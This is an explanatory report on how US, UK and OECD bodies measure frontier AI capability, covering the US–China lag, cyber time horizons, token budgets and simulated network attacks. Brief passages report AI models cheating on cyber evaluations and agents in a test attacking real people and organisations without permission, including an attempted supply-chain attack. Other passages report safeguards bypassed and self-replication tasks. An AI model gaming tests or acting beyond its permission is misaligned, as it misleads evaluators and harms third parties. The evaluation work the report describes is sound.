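CAISI used hidden tasks for two of the benchmarks, ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and CAISI's own PortBench. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult hacking challenges.

GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore solve it about 93% of the time. DeepSeek's technical report presented V4 as roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found V4 closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

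CAISI used a larger set of results, covering 35 models and 16 benchmarks, to place the models on a trend. It weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. It also fixed the token budget and the software around the model in tests where the model works as an agent. To check that it had set V4 up properly, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond.

### From points to months

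To express the gap as a length of time, CAISI looks for the date when American models reached the Chinese model's score. If GPT-5 also had about 800 points when OpenAI released it in August 2025, the best American score rose by 460 points in the eight and a half months until GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month.

Scores rose unevenly. Opus 4.6 came out six months after GPT-5 and scored about 200 points higher, a gain of 33 points a month. GPT-5.5 followed eleven weeks later and scored another 261 points higher, or about 100 a month. A gap of 460 points would equal 14 months of progress at the slower rate, but only four and a half at the faster one.

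CAISI reduces this problem by fitting a straight line to each country's frontier models, meaning those that scored higher than every earlier model from the same country. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) starts the lines with OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model that reasons at length before answering. Shaded bands show the range of other plausible lines. A straight line is a reasonable summary but hides any recent change of pace.

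CAISI's 28-point margin of error for DeepSeek's score equals only about two weeks of progress at the average rate. It covers chance variation in the results but not larger sources of uncertainty, such as CAISI's choice of benchmarks and how long companies keep finished models to themselves. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

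In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes this backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one, the time China will need to reach the current American level. The backward-looking gap can stay the same however good the newest American model is. If GPT-5.5 had scored 1,500, DeepSeek V4 would still have matched a model from eight months earlier. Using trend lines, scaling01 estimated a backward-looking gap of about six months for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, but predicted that Chinese models would need 11 months to match Mythos Preview. An official could easily mistake "eight months behind" for a forecast of when China will catch up.

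### From DeepSeek V3.1 to Kimi K3

The United States and Britain tested only the last model in the series together.

| Published | Chinese model | Testers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 and two older models | CAISI | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | Best Chinese model so far, a modest improvement on V3.1 |
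| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Similar to GPT-5, about eight months older |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Similar to GPT-5.2, about six months older |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Cyber only: well below the best US models, above GLM-5.2 |

The first two reports compared models test by test. In the second, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one set of competition mathematics problems, 93.1% to 91.8%, but solved only 40% of the Cybench hacking exercises, compared with GPT-5's 73.5%. DeepSeek V4's results half a year later were similar, level in mathematics and far behind in hacking.

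With GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, the Chinese lag in June 2026 was instead shorter in cyber, the domain that worried officials most, than in general ability. CAISI fitted a separate scale for cyber tasks and found the model similar to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. GLM-5.2's overall ability matched that of a model six months older.

CAISI's estimate of China's overall lag fell from eight months to six between April and June, but some of that change could come from differences in the tests. The July index covers 15 benchmarks, and none of them is for abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 percentage points. CAISI had also added ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. CAISI could have settled the question by running DeepSeek V4 through the new set and publishing its overall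 score.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and UK AISI and CAISI published their joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a week later. The report explains that K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run. They estimated its overall cyber score from ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks, and therefore gave it a wider confidence interval than the other models. ExploitBench awards partial credit for up to 16 steps towards a full attack, but steps in the same attack depend on one another, so scoring them separately adds less information than it seems to. The 41 tasks also all involve flaws in the same piece of software, so a model that happened to know that software well would score higher than its general hacking ability warrants.

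The gap was large enough that this hardly affects the conclusion. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks. The difference between the two Chinese models is less certain. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had given GLM-5.2 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9, and the joint report does not explain the increase.

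The institutes also tested K3's ability to carry out a simulated attack on a company network, but left the result out of the overall score. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

### Did the choice of tests decide the result?

Florian Brand argued in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open models (Brand and Lambert, 2026), that the benchmarks CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 explain most of DeepSeek V4's low score. CAISI's results support this. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points on those three and by no more than seven on any of the other six. Across those six, V4 averaged 88% and Opus 4.6 averaged 87%, which is consistent with DeepSeek's claim that the two were about equal. Under CAISI's weighting, the three benchmarks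 make up half of the total for the nine tests V4 took, because CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 were each the only test in their domain.

Brand also objected to the three because CAISI gave V4 only some of the hacking challenges, used the statistical model to fill in the rest, and scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

But the six benchmarks on which DeepSeek looks strong are poor evidence that it equals the American models. All six are public, so contamination is possible, and four are nearly saturated, with every model scoring 87% or more. The three that Brand named are harder, and two of those are not public. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. The eight-month lag therefore reflects a real weakness on difficult and unfamiliar tasks, though a user who mainly wants help with science questions or routine programming might hardly notice it.

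DeepSeek did just as badly on the hacking challenges, which CAISI describes as a public benchmark, as on the hidden tests, so secrecy alone explains little of the result. By July, PortBench was the only one of the nine current capability tests that outsiders could not run. CAISI promised a detailed description of it, which would help outsiders judge whether it measures general programming ability or one rather unusual skill.

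The choice of domains is harder to defend on purely scientific grounds. The index gives equal weight to cyber, software, science, mathematics and abstract puzzles, and omits writing, images and most office work. These priorities are reasonable for a body concerned with national security, but they aren't a neutral definition of AI capability, and Chinese companies may do better in other areas. For instance, scaling01 noted that K3 led a public ranking for building attractive web pages.

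A single ability score also assumes that models differ mainly in how strong they are, not in what they are good at. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single ability with four, partly because some tasks that are trivial for people remain hard for AI. The post also cites Epoch AI's finding that benchmark scores reflect a general ability plus a second pattern, which Epoch calls "Claudiness". CAISI's own results for GLM-5.2 show a different lag for cyber than overall, which is a good reason to publish a score for each domain beside the total.

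Another objection is technical. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that psychologists designed the standard IRT tools for exams taken by people. AI benchmarks have far fewer test takers and far more questions, and the models' abilities may be skewed or clustered. CAISI's index covers 35 models and more than 900 tasks, so CAISI must estimate each task's difficulty from at most 35 results, many of them from closely related models. This should matter less for a 460-point gap than for a 50-point one, such as that between DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

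Brand's most practical complaint was about elicitation. CAISI runs every model in the same simple agent software with a fixed token budget, whereas companies train their models to work in fuller tools such as Claude Code. Brand noted that some benchmarks with simple setups suggest AI cannot yet translate a whole application into another programming language, although the developers of Bun, a widely used programming tool, had used AI to do so in a conversion involving a million lines of code. Better software would probably raise all the scores, and it isn't obvious whose would rise most. But a fixed token budget could put Chinese models at a disadvantage if, as scaling01 believes, they need more reasoning to get the same answer. CAISI did adapt its setup in one respect, using Z.ai's recommended prompt for the mathematics tests. Without it, GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower.

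### An agency with a stake in the answer

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. When the first report came out, Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The Decoder wrote in *China is falling behind in the AI race* that CAISI probably has its own political agenda.

The reports are more balanced than Lutnick's statement. In September 2025 CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. But in May 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. In July it judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release, and potentially harder to hijack than the other Chinese open models it had tested. CAISI would have been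 unlikely to publish these findings if it only wanted to please Lutnick.

Political influence could still affect which questions CAISI asks. Its first report measured how often models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives, but included no similar test for American narratives. Involving the UK in the Kimi K3 evaluation provided some protection because a second government had to agree to the results, but CAISI produced the eight-month figure without such a partner.

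### Other estimates of the gap

Epoch AI publishes the most similar measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It also uses IRT, but on whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which measures how sharply it separates models near its difficulty level. Epoch AI compares two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and ARC-AGI, which has a steep one. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The ECI scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. CAISI's version has no slope and in effect treats all tasks as equally informative.

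| Measure | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's score | DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026 | about 8 months |
| ECI, Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| ECI, Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| ECI, scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months; 6.1 from trend lines |
| Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 months; 2.9 from trend lines |
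| Stanford's AI Index | Best US and Chinese models, March 2026 | 2.7% |

CAISI's eight-month figure is at the high end of the range Epoch AI found, but well within it. The four-month figure for open models comes from *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026). Comparing open and closed models isn't quite the same as comparing Chinese and American ones, since some Chinese models are closed and some American models are open.

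Their average gap of 8 ECI points can equal four, seven or eight and a half months, depending on how points are converted into time. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. Edwards and Emberson compare the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

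The figures from Artificial Analysis are low for a different reason. According to scaling01, 58% of that index consists of agent tasks and short programming problems, which K3 is good at. On the day after K3's release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated the race as level. Six days later, the joint cyber report showed K3 scoring less than half as much as the leading American models. Both accounts were defensible because they concerned different abilities.

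The AI Index figure is the least useful for this purpose. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) quotes the index's conclusion that the gap "has effectively closed", with the top American model leading by 2.7%. The size of a percentage gap depends on where the scale starts. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 was 37% below GPT-5.5. On the ECI, Kimi K2.6, another Chinese model from that April, was only 4% below GPT-5.5, mostly because ECI scores for current models are all around 150. Neither percentage shows how long Chinese models would take to catch up.

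Observers also disagree about whether the gap is growing. Brand and Lambert read CAISI's May chart as showing a widening gap, and so did The Decoder, which contrasted it with a fairly steady gap on the Artificial Analysis index. But tomwong001, in *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, estimated the chart's values and found that both countries were improving at about the same rate. CAISI's written findings mention only the eight-month gap. After K3's release, Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* put the gap at perhaps three to five months. By late November, however, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that the gap could grow to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

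### What the figure was for

The Action Plan called for the evaluations to inform the government about foreign competition and the risks of foreign AI. Lutnick used the first evaluation to argue against relying on Chinese models. The lag does little to support that argument, because businesses choosing a model care more about price, security and whether it is good enough. CAISI's security tests are more relevant. CAISI found in September 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

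A lag in months is more useful for planning defences. If an American company's model gains a dangerous ability, officials can use the lag to estimate when anyone will be able to download a model with the same ability and remove its safeguards. For cyberattacks, the GLM-5.2 report suggests planning for about four months instead of eight. Even four months may be too long, because CAISI and its British partner turned off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, which ordinary attackers cannot do. The strongest model a criminal can use freely may therefore already be a Chinese one.

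Such warnings have to come quickly. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) is a Chinese translation of a 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. According to the translation, the report put China's lag at three to 12 months and asked the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major release. CAISI took a month to publish its full report on GLM-5.2, and CAISI and AISI together took a week to publish a much narrower one on Kimi K3. A 72-hour report would probably have to rely on even fewer tests, so it could warn of a large jump in one dangerous skill but couldn't confidently update the overall lag. CAISI's public reports have since ended, leaving outside estimates such as the ECI to continue the series.

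The lag is least useful for judging export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. A steady lag of eight months could mean that the controls are working, since Chinese companies have not caught up, or that they are failing, since Chinese companies have not fallen further behind. Axios reports that Chinese companies have obtained restricted chips through smuggling, and that Anthropic accuses Moonshot and others of distilling its models on an industrial scale. If distillation is keeping Chinese companies close, faster American progress would also speed up Chinese progress, and the lag could stay much the same whether or not the chip controls had any effect.

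## The UK's measure of how long a cyber task AI can complete

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI cyber capability in human working time, which means more to someone protecting a company's network than a 460-point lead on CAISI's index. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and that two new models were well above that trend.

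### Access by agreement

AISI gets early access to models through voluntary agreements. Several AI companies promised at the UK's 2023 AI summit to let governments evaluate their models, according to the trade association techUK (2024). AISI has since described voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI, and made agreements with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and Microsoft in May 2026. It concentrates on models it expects to match or surpass the best existing ones, which suits measuring a trend that uses only the best model at each date. If a leading company withdrew, AISI could still test its models after release, but officials would have less time to prepare.

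The agreements also let AISI test the same model more than once. After AISI reported on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it received a later version of the model, which did better on cyber tests. Anyone who relied on the first report would have underestimated the model.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was its first public account of what it had learned from testing more than 30 systems over two years.

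| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | just over 10% success, early 2024 | 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | under 5%, late 2023 | over 40% |
| Simplified tasks an AI would need to copy itself to other computers | under 5%, early 2023 | over 60% |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below experts, 2022 | 60% above experts |
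| Expert time needed to defeat a model's safeguards on biology | 10 minutes | over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

The biology percentages are relative to the score of experts with doctorates or similar experience. Those experts scored 38%, so a model 60% above them scored about 61%. An apprentice-level cyber task is one for someone with less than a year of experience. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete some expert-level cyber tasks, which usually require more than ten years of experience. AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, though some safeguards took much more effort than others.

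Success rates like these are easy to understand but awkward for tracking a trend, because they can't exceed 100%. A model that goes from 10% to 50% on apprentice-level tasks can at most double its score after that, however much it improves. Task length has no such limit, provided testers can keep making longer tasks.

### From test results to a doubling time

METR, a research nonprofit, introduced the time horizon for software tasks in March 2025, and AISI adapted the method to cyber tasks. AISI's "narrow cyber suite" consists of self-contained challenges in which a model must find and exploit a weakness, for example in a website or a program whose source code it cannot see.

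The testers first establish how long each task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes hiring professionals with about five years of experience on average and taking the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. If three people finish in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is the cube root of 30 × 60 × 120, or 60 minutes. AISI timed experts on over a third of its cyber tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

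Next, the testers run each model several times on every task and record whether it succeeds. They then fit a curve that relates success to task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give METR's original equation:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *t* is the time a human needs for a task and *p* is the model's chance of completing it. The left side is the logit of *p*, as in CAISI's index. A more capable model has a higher α, and β is how much the logit falls each time the task length doubles. The equation uses the logarithm of time because going from one minute to two is a much bigger step than from 60 minutes to 61.

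Suppose a model gets these results:

| Human time | log₂ of minutes | Success rate | Odds | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2 | 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 16 minutes | 4 | 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 64 minutes | 6 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 256 minutes | 8 | 25% | 1 to 3 | −1.10 |

The logit falls by 1.10 for every two doublings of length, so β is 0.55. Since the logit is 0 when log₂ *t* is 6, α is 6 × 0.55 = 3.30. (Real results do not lie exactly on a line, and software finds the curve that fits best.) Rearranging the equation gives the time horizon for any success rate *q*:

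log₂ *t*_q = (α − ln(*q* / (1 − *q*))) / β

For a success rate of 50%, the odds are 1 to 1 and their logarithm is 0, so log₂ *t* = 3.30 / 0.55 = 6 and the horizon is 64 minutes. For 80%, the odds are 4 to 1 and their logarithm is 1.39, so log₂ *t* = (3.30 − 1.39) / 0.55 ≈ 3.47 and the horizon is about 11 minutes. The same model's horizon therefore depends on the success rate required. METR usually quotes the 50% horizon, but AISI's May 2026 analysis used 80%.

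The last step is to fit an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models over time:

*H* = *H*₀ × 2^(*m* / *D*)

*H*₀ is the horizon at the start, *m* is the number of months since then, and *D* is the doubling time. The horizon follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the model above has an 80% horizon of 11 minutes, a second model released six months later has a horizon of 22 minutes, and a third released six months after that has a horizon of 88 minutes. The horizon has doubled three times in 12 months, and the best-fitting line has a doubling time of four months. Leaving out the last model would give a doubling time of six months, and leaving out the first would give three.

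A time horizon reflects how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work on its own. METR says AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

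### METR's estimates for software

METR's series is older than AISI's and mainly covers software engineering, with some machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR (2026), the 50% horizon in the original version doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

| Model | 50% horizon on METR's tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
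| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |

The 80% horizon has grown faster since late 2024. AISI calculated from METR's data that it had doubled every 4.2 months since the release of OpenAI's o1-preview, or every 4.0 months if Mythos Preview is included.

The later figures are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference of about 15 months of progress at a doubling time of 4.2 months. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but decided in March that this was much too low. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

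METR responded in November with new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI tests, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

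### From eight months to 4.7

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. The Trends Report called this figure an upper bound. By February 2026 the estimated doubling time at 80% reliability had fallen to 4.7 months. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months.

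The two estimates cover different periods, so they don't show that the rate of progress nearly doubled in three months. The Trends Report's chart goes back to early 2023, when models could complete cyber tasks of less than ten minutes. The February estimate starts in late 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models. A shorter doubling time for the later period is still evidence that progress has sped up. But some of the difference could come from revised task lengths, because the earlier chart used only experts' estimates and the later analysis included timed attempts.

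AISI fitted the curve to only a few models, so it tested how much the 4.7-month estimate depended on each one. Leaving out any single model gave an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model explains the faster trend. An error in how AISI measures tasks could still affect the results for all the models.

Two models then beat the forecast implied by either rate. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, those of eight hours or more, on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit on how much text it could process. AISI excluded both models from the 4.7-month estimate and said it was unclear whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

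AISI's tasks showed that both models were above the trend, but were too easy to show how far above. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80%, testers need tasks long enough for the model to fail. AISI's longest task was 12 hours, and Mythos Preview did not fail it. A success-rate curve that drops just beyond 12 hours would fit those results about as well as one that drops at 40 hours.

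Even without saturation, six tasks would be a weak basis for measuring the longest horizons, because another six might suit AI models much better or worse. AISI also has only a few human timings for these tasks, and a different group of experts might have been considerably faster or slower.

### Would better human times change the trend?

Errors in human completion times affect the horizon much more than the doubling time. If every task takes an expert twice as long as AISI estimates, every model's horizon also doubles, but the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this on METR's data. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed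 by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. For example, if the experts who did METR's long tasks were stronger than those who did its short ones, the recorded times for the long tasks would be too low. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data. This kind of error is a particular concern for AISI, whose longest tasks have the fewest timings.

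Nguyen and Fithian found another problem with METR's 228 software tasks. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs to improve much less to raise its horizon from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. AISI gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, which is in the middle of that range. If cyber tasks also have a range where difficulty barely changes, models could have passed through it quickly, and part of the rapid growth since late 2024 would be due more to the tasks than to improvement in the models.

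AISI's 4.7 months is reassuringly close to the 4.2 months from METR's data, but the two results are only partly independent. The two organisations used different tasks and a somewhat different selection of models, but they shared a method, and both assumed that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI in a regular way.

### How the token limit affects the result

AISI stopped each attempt after 2.5 million tokens. This limit kept results comparable between older and newer models, and it made the newest ones fail often enough for AISI to estimate a horizon. It also made the models look less capable than they were. AISI and the security company Irregular had reported a similar problem in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, arguing that testers need large token budgets to understand recent models' cyber abilities.

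By early July 2026, AISI had measured the effect of the token limit. Its *More compute, more capability* estimated that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the best 80% horizon from roughly two hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation if the longest task was still 12 hours, as it was in May. For models released in the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the higher limit. If the same were true for the whole period since late 2024, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months instead of 4.7.

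A low token limit makes progress look slower than it is, for two reasons. Long tasks need more tokens, so they reach a fixed limit first. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task a person could do in a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's. Newer models also make better use of extra tokens than older ones, so a low limit hides more of their ability.

Officials worried about attackers should probably give more weight to the higher figure, because a well-funded attacker can buy 50 million tokens and the price of a token keeps falling. The series with the lower limit remains useful for comparing models under constant conditions. The international Network leaves the choice of limit to evaluators. AISI now tests at several token limits and is trying to find out how many tokens a test needs before results stop improving.

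Higher token budgets don't help on every test. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. More tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an attack to see whether it succeeds. Progress is also uneven, with newer models doing worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

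### Attacks on simulated networks

Attacking a company takes more than finding one flaw, so AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to carry out a long series of steps in the right order. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and the other, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. AISI didn't use the ranges to calculate time horizons because it had only two, but they provide a useful check on the trend.

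*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the corporate network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, without requiring special skill from the person running the model. The best single run reached step 22. On the industrial system, the newest models averaged fewer than two of its seven steps.

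| Model | Corporate network completed | Industrial system completed |
|---|---|---|
| Best of seven models to February 2026 | never | never |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | not solved |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

Results from the ranges support the view that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were a real advance, since finishing 32 steps in order is much harder than solving short puzzles. They also confirm that the token limit matters. No model completed the corporate attack with a limit below 30 million tokens, which is 12 times the limit used for the 4.7-month figure.

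But it is hard to measure the rate of progress with the ranges. Steps differ in difficulty, so a model that completes twice as many isn't necessarily twice as capable. AISI's estimate of how long a human expert would need for the corporate attack is 14 hours in the study of seven models and about 20 hours in *More compute, more capability*. The simulated networks were also small and undefended, and the agent started with access to them. An attacker targeting a real company has to get in first and then avoid detection.

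In May AISI said that it was building harder ranges and adding active defences. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported on 2 December that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both beaten the hardest one, "Zero Energy". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the range contained no deliberately planted flaw, so the models had to find a weakness of their own. This removes one objection to earlier tests, that their designers had left a way in. The result is a milestone, but it doesn't yield a new doubling time.

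### From test hours to real work

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that horizons from benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam compared horizons extrapolated from METR's series with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use their companies' models. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. METR has made a milder version of this point, noting that its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score, and that the agents it tested did worse on messier tasks.

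The gap is probably smaller for cyberattacks than for research, because an attacker can usually tell at once whether a break-in has worked and can try again if it hasn't. However, Naam's comparison is a good reason not to assume that an AI with a 14-hour horizon can do most of what a security expert does in two working days.

The tests can also go wrong in ways that the statistics don't capture. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If testers miss a case in which a model finds the answer without doing the task, they will overestimate its horizon. A more serious problem occurred a few weeks later, when agents in a routine cyber test took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI later investigated why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker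 compromises software that others depend on. AISI has since strengthened the security of its testing, but said in October that work remained. Tests of dangerous abilities can themselves cause harm, and the risk increases as testers give agents larger budgets and more realistic targets.

On 12 October, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, guidance on gaps in how companies train and evaluate frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). The guidance covers the practices that AISI considers most urgent and how it will work with industry and others to develop them. AISI could not require companies to adopt these practices.

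### How the results reached businesses

AISI publishes its measurements but leaves most of the advice to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that helps British organisations defend against cyberattacks. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the findings inform policy decisions and AISI's regular discussions with AI companies and national security agencies. Developers use the findings to strengthen safeguards and decide how to release a model.

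In spring 2026, AISI and the NCSC published joint work on how defenders could use advanced AI. When AISI released its doubling times in May, it told organisations to invest in basic security immediately and referred them to new NCSC advice on using AI models to find vulnerabilities. In June, the NCSC and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). AISI had used almost the same words about its doubling times, though the agencies also have access to secret intelligence.

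AISI also measured how soon such abilities become freely available. In July, it found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months, so businesses now have less time to prepare.

The response to "Zero Energy" was the quickest. On 1 December, the NCSC said in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier AI had changed the risks for all organisations. KBY Technologies summarised the agency's advice to IT teams as exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing security updates within hours.

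A company should do both whether the horizon doubles every 4.7 months or every eight. The doubling time is more useful for deciding how often the company should review its defences. If it reviews them once a year, the horizon would be nearly six times as long by the next review if the February trend continued, or nearly three times as long if the November one did.

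## The OECD's levels of AI capability and its scenarios to 2030

In June 2025 the OECD published its AI Capability Indicators for readers without technical training. An education minister deciding what schools should teach, for example, can do little with a cyber time horizon or a score of 800 on CAISI's scale. The indicators rate AI from 1 to 5 in nine human abilities, where 5 means that AI can do everything people can. The OECD, best known in education for its PISA tests of 15-year-olds, describes its eventual goal in *From PISA to AI* as "a PISA for AI".

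### How the experts built the scales

The OECD worked on its AI capability scales for five years. According to its paper *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped to develop them. In late 2024, another 25 researchers in AI, psychology and education reviewed the scales, some judging the whole framework and others a single scale. The project also drafted a scale for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the published set. The OECD calls the current version of the framework a beta and has asked researchers to correct it.

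The OECD's scales cover nine human abilities, few enough for an official to keep in mind. Labour economists usually study technology task by task, but a modern economy has thousands of work tasks, and most of them draw on several abilities at once. Human abilities also change very little, so the OECD expects its scales to stay useful as benchmarks are replaced.

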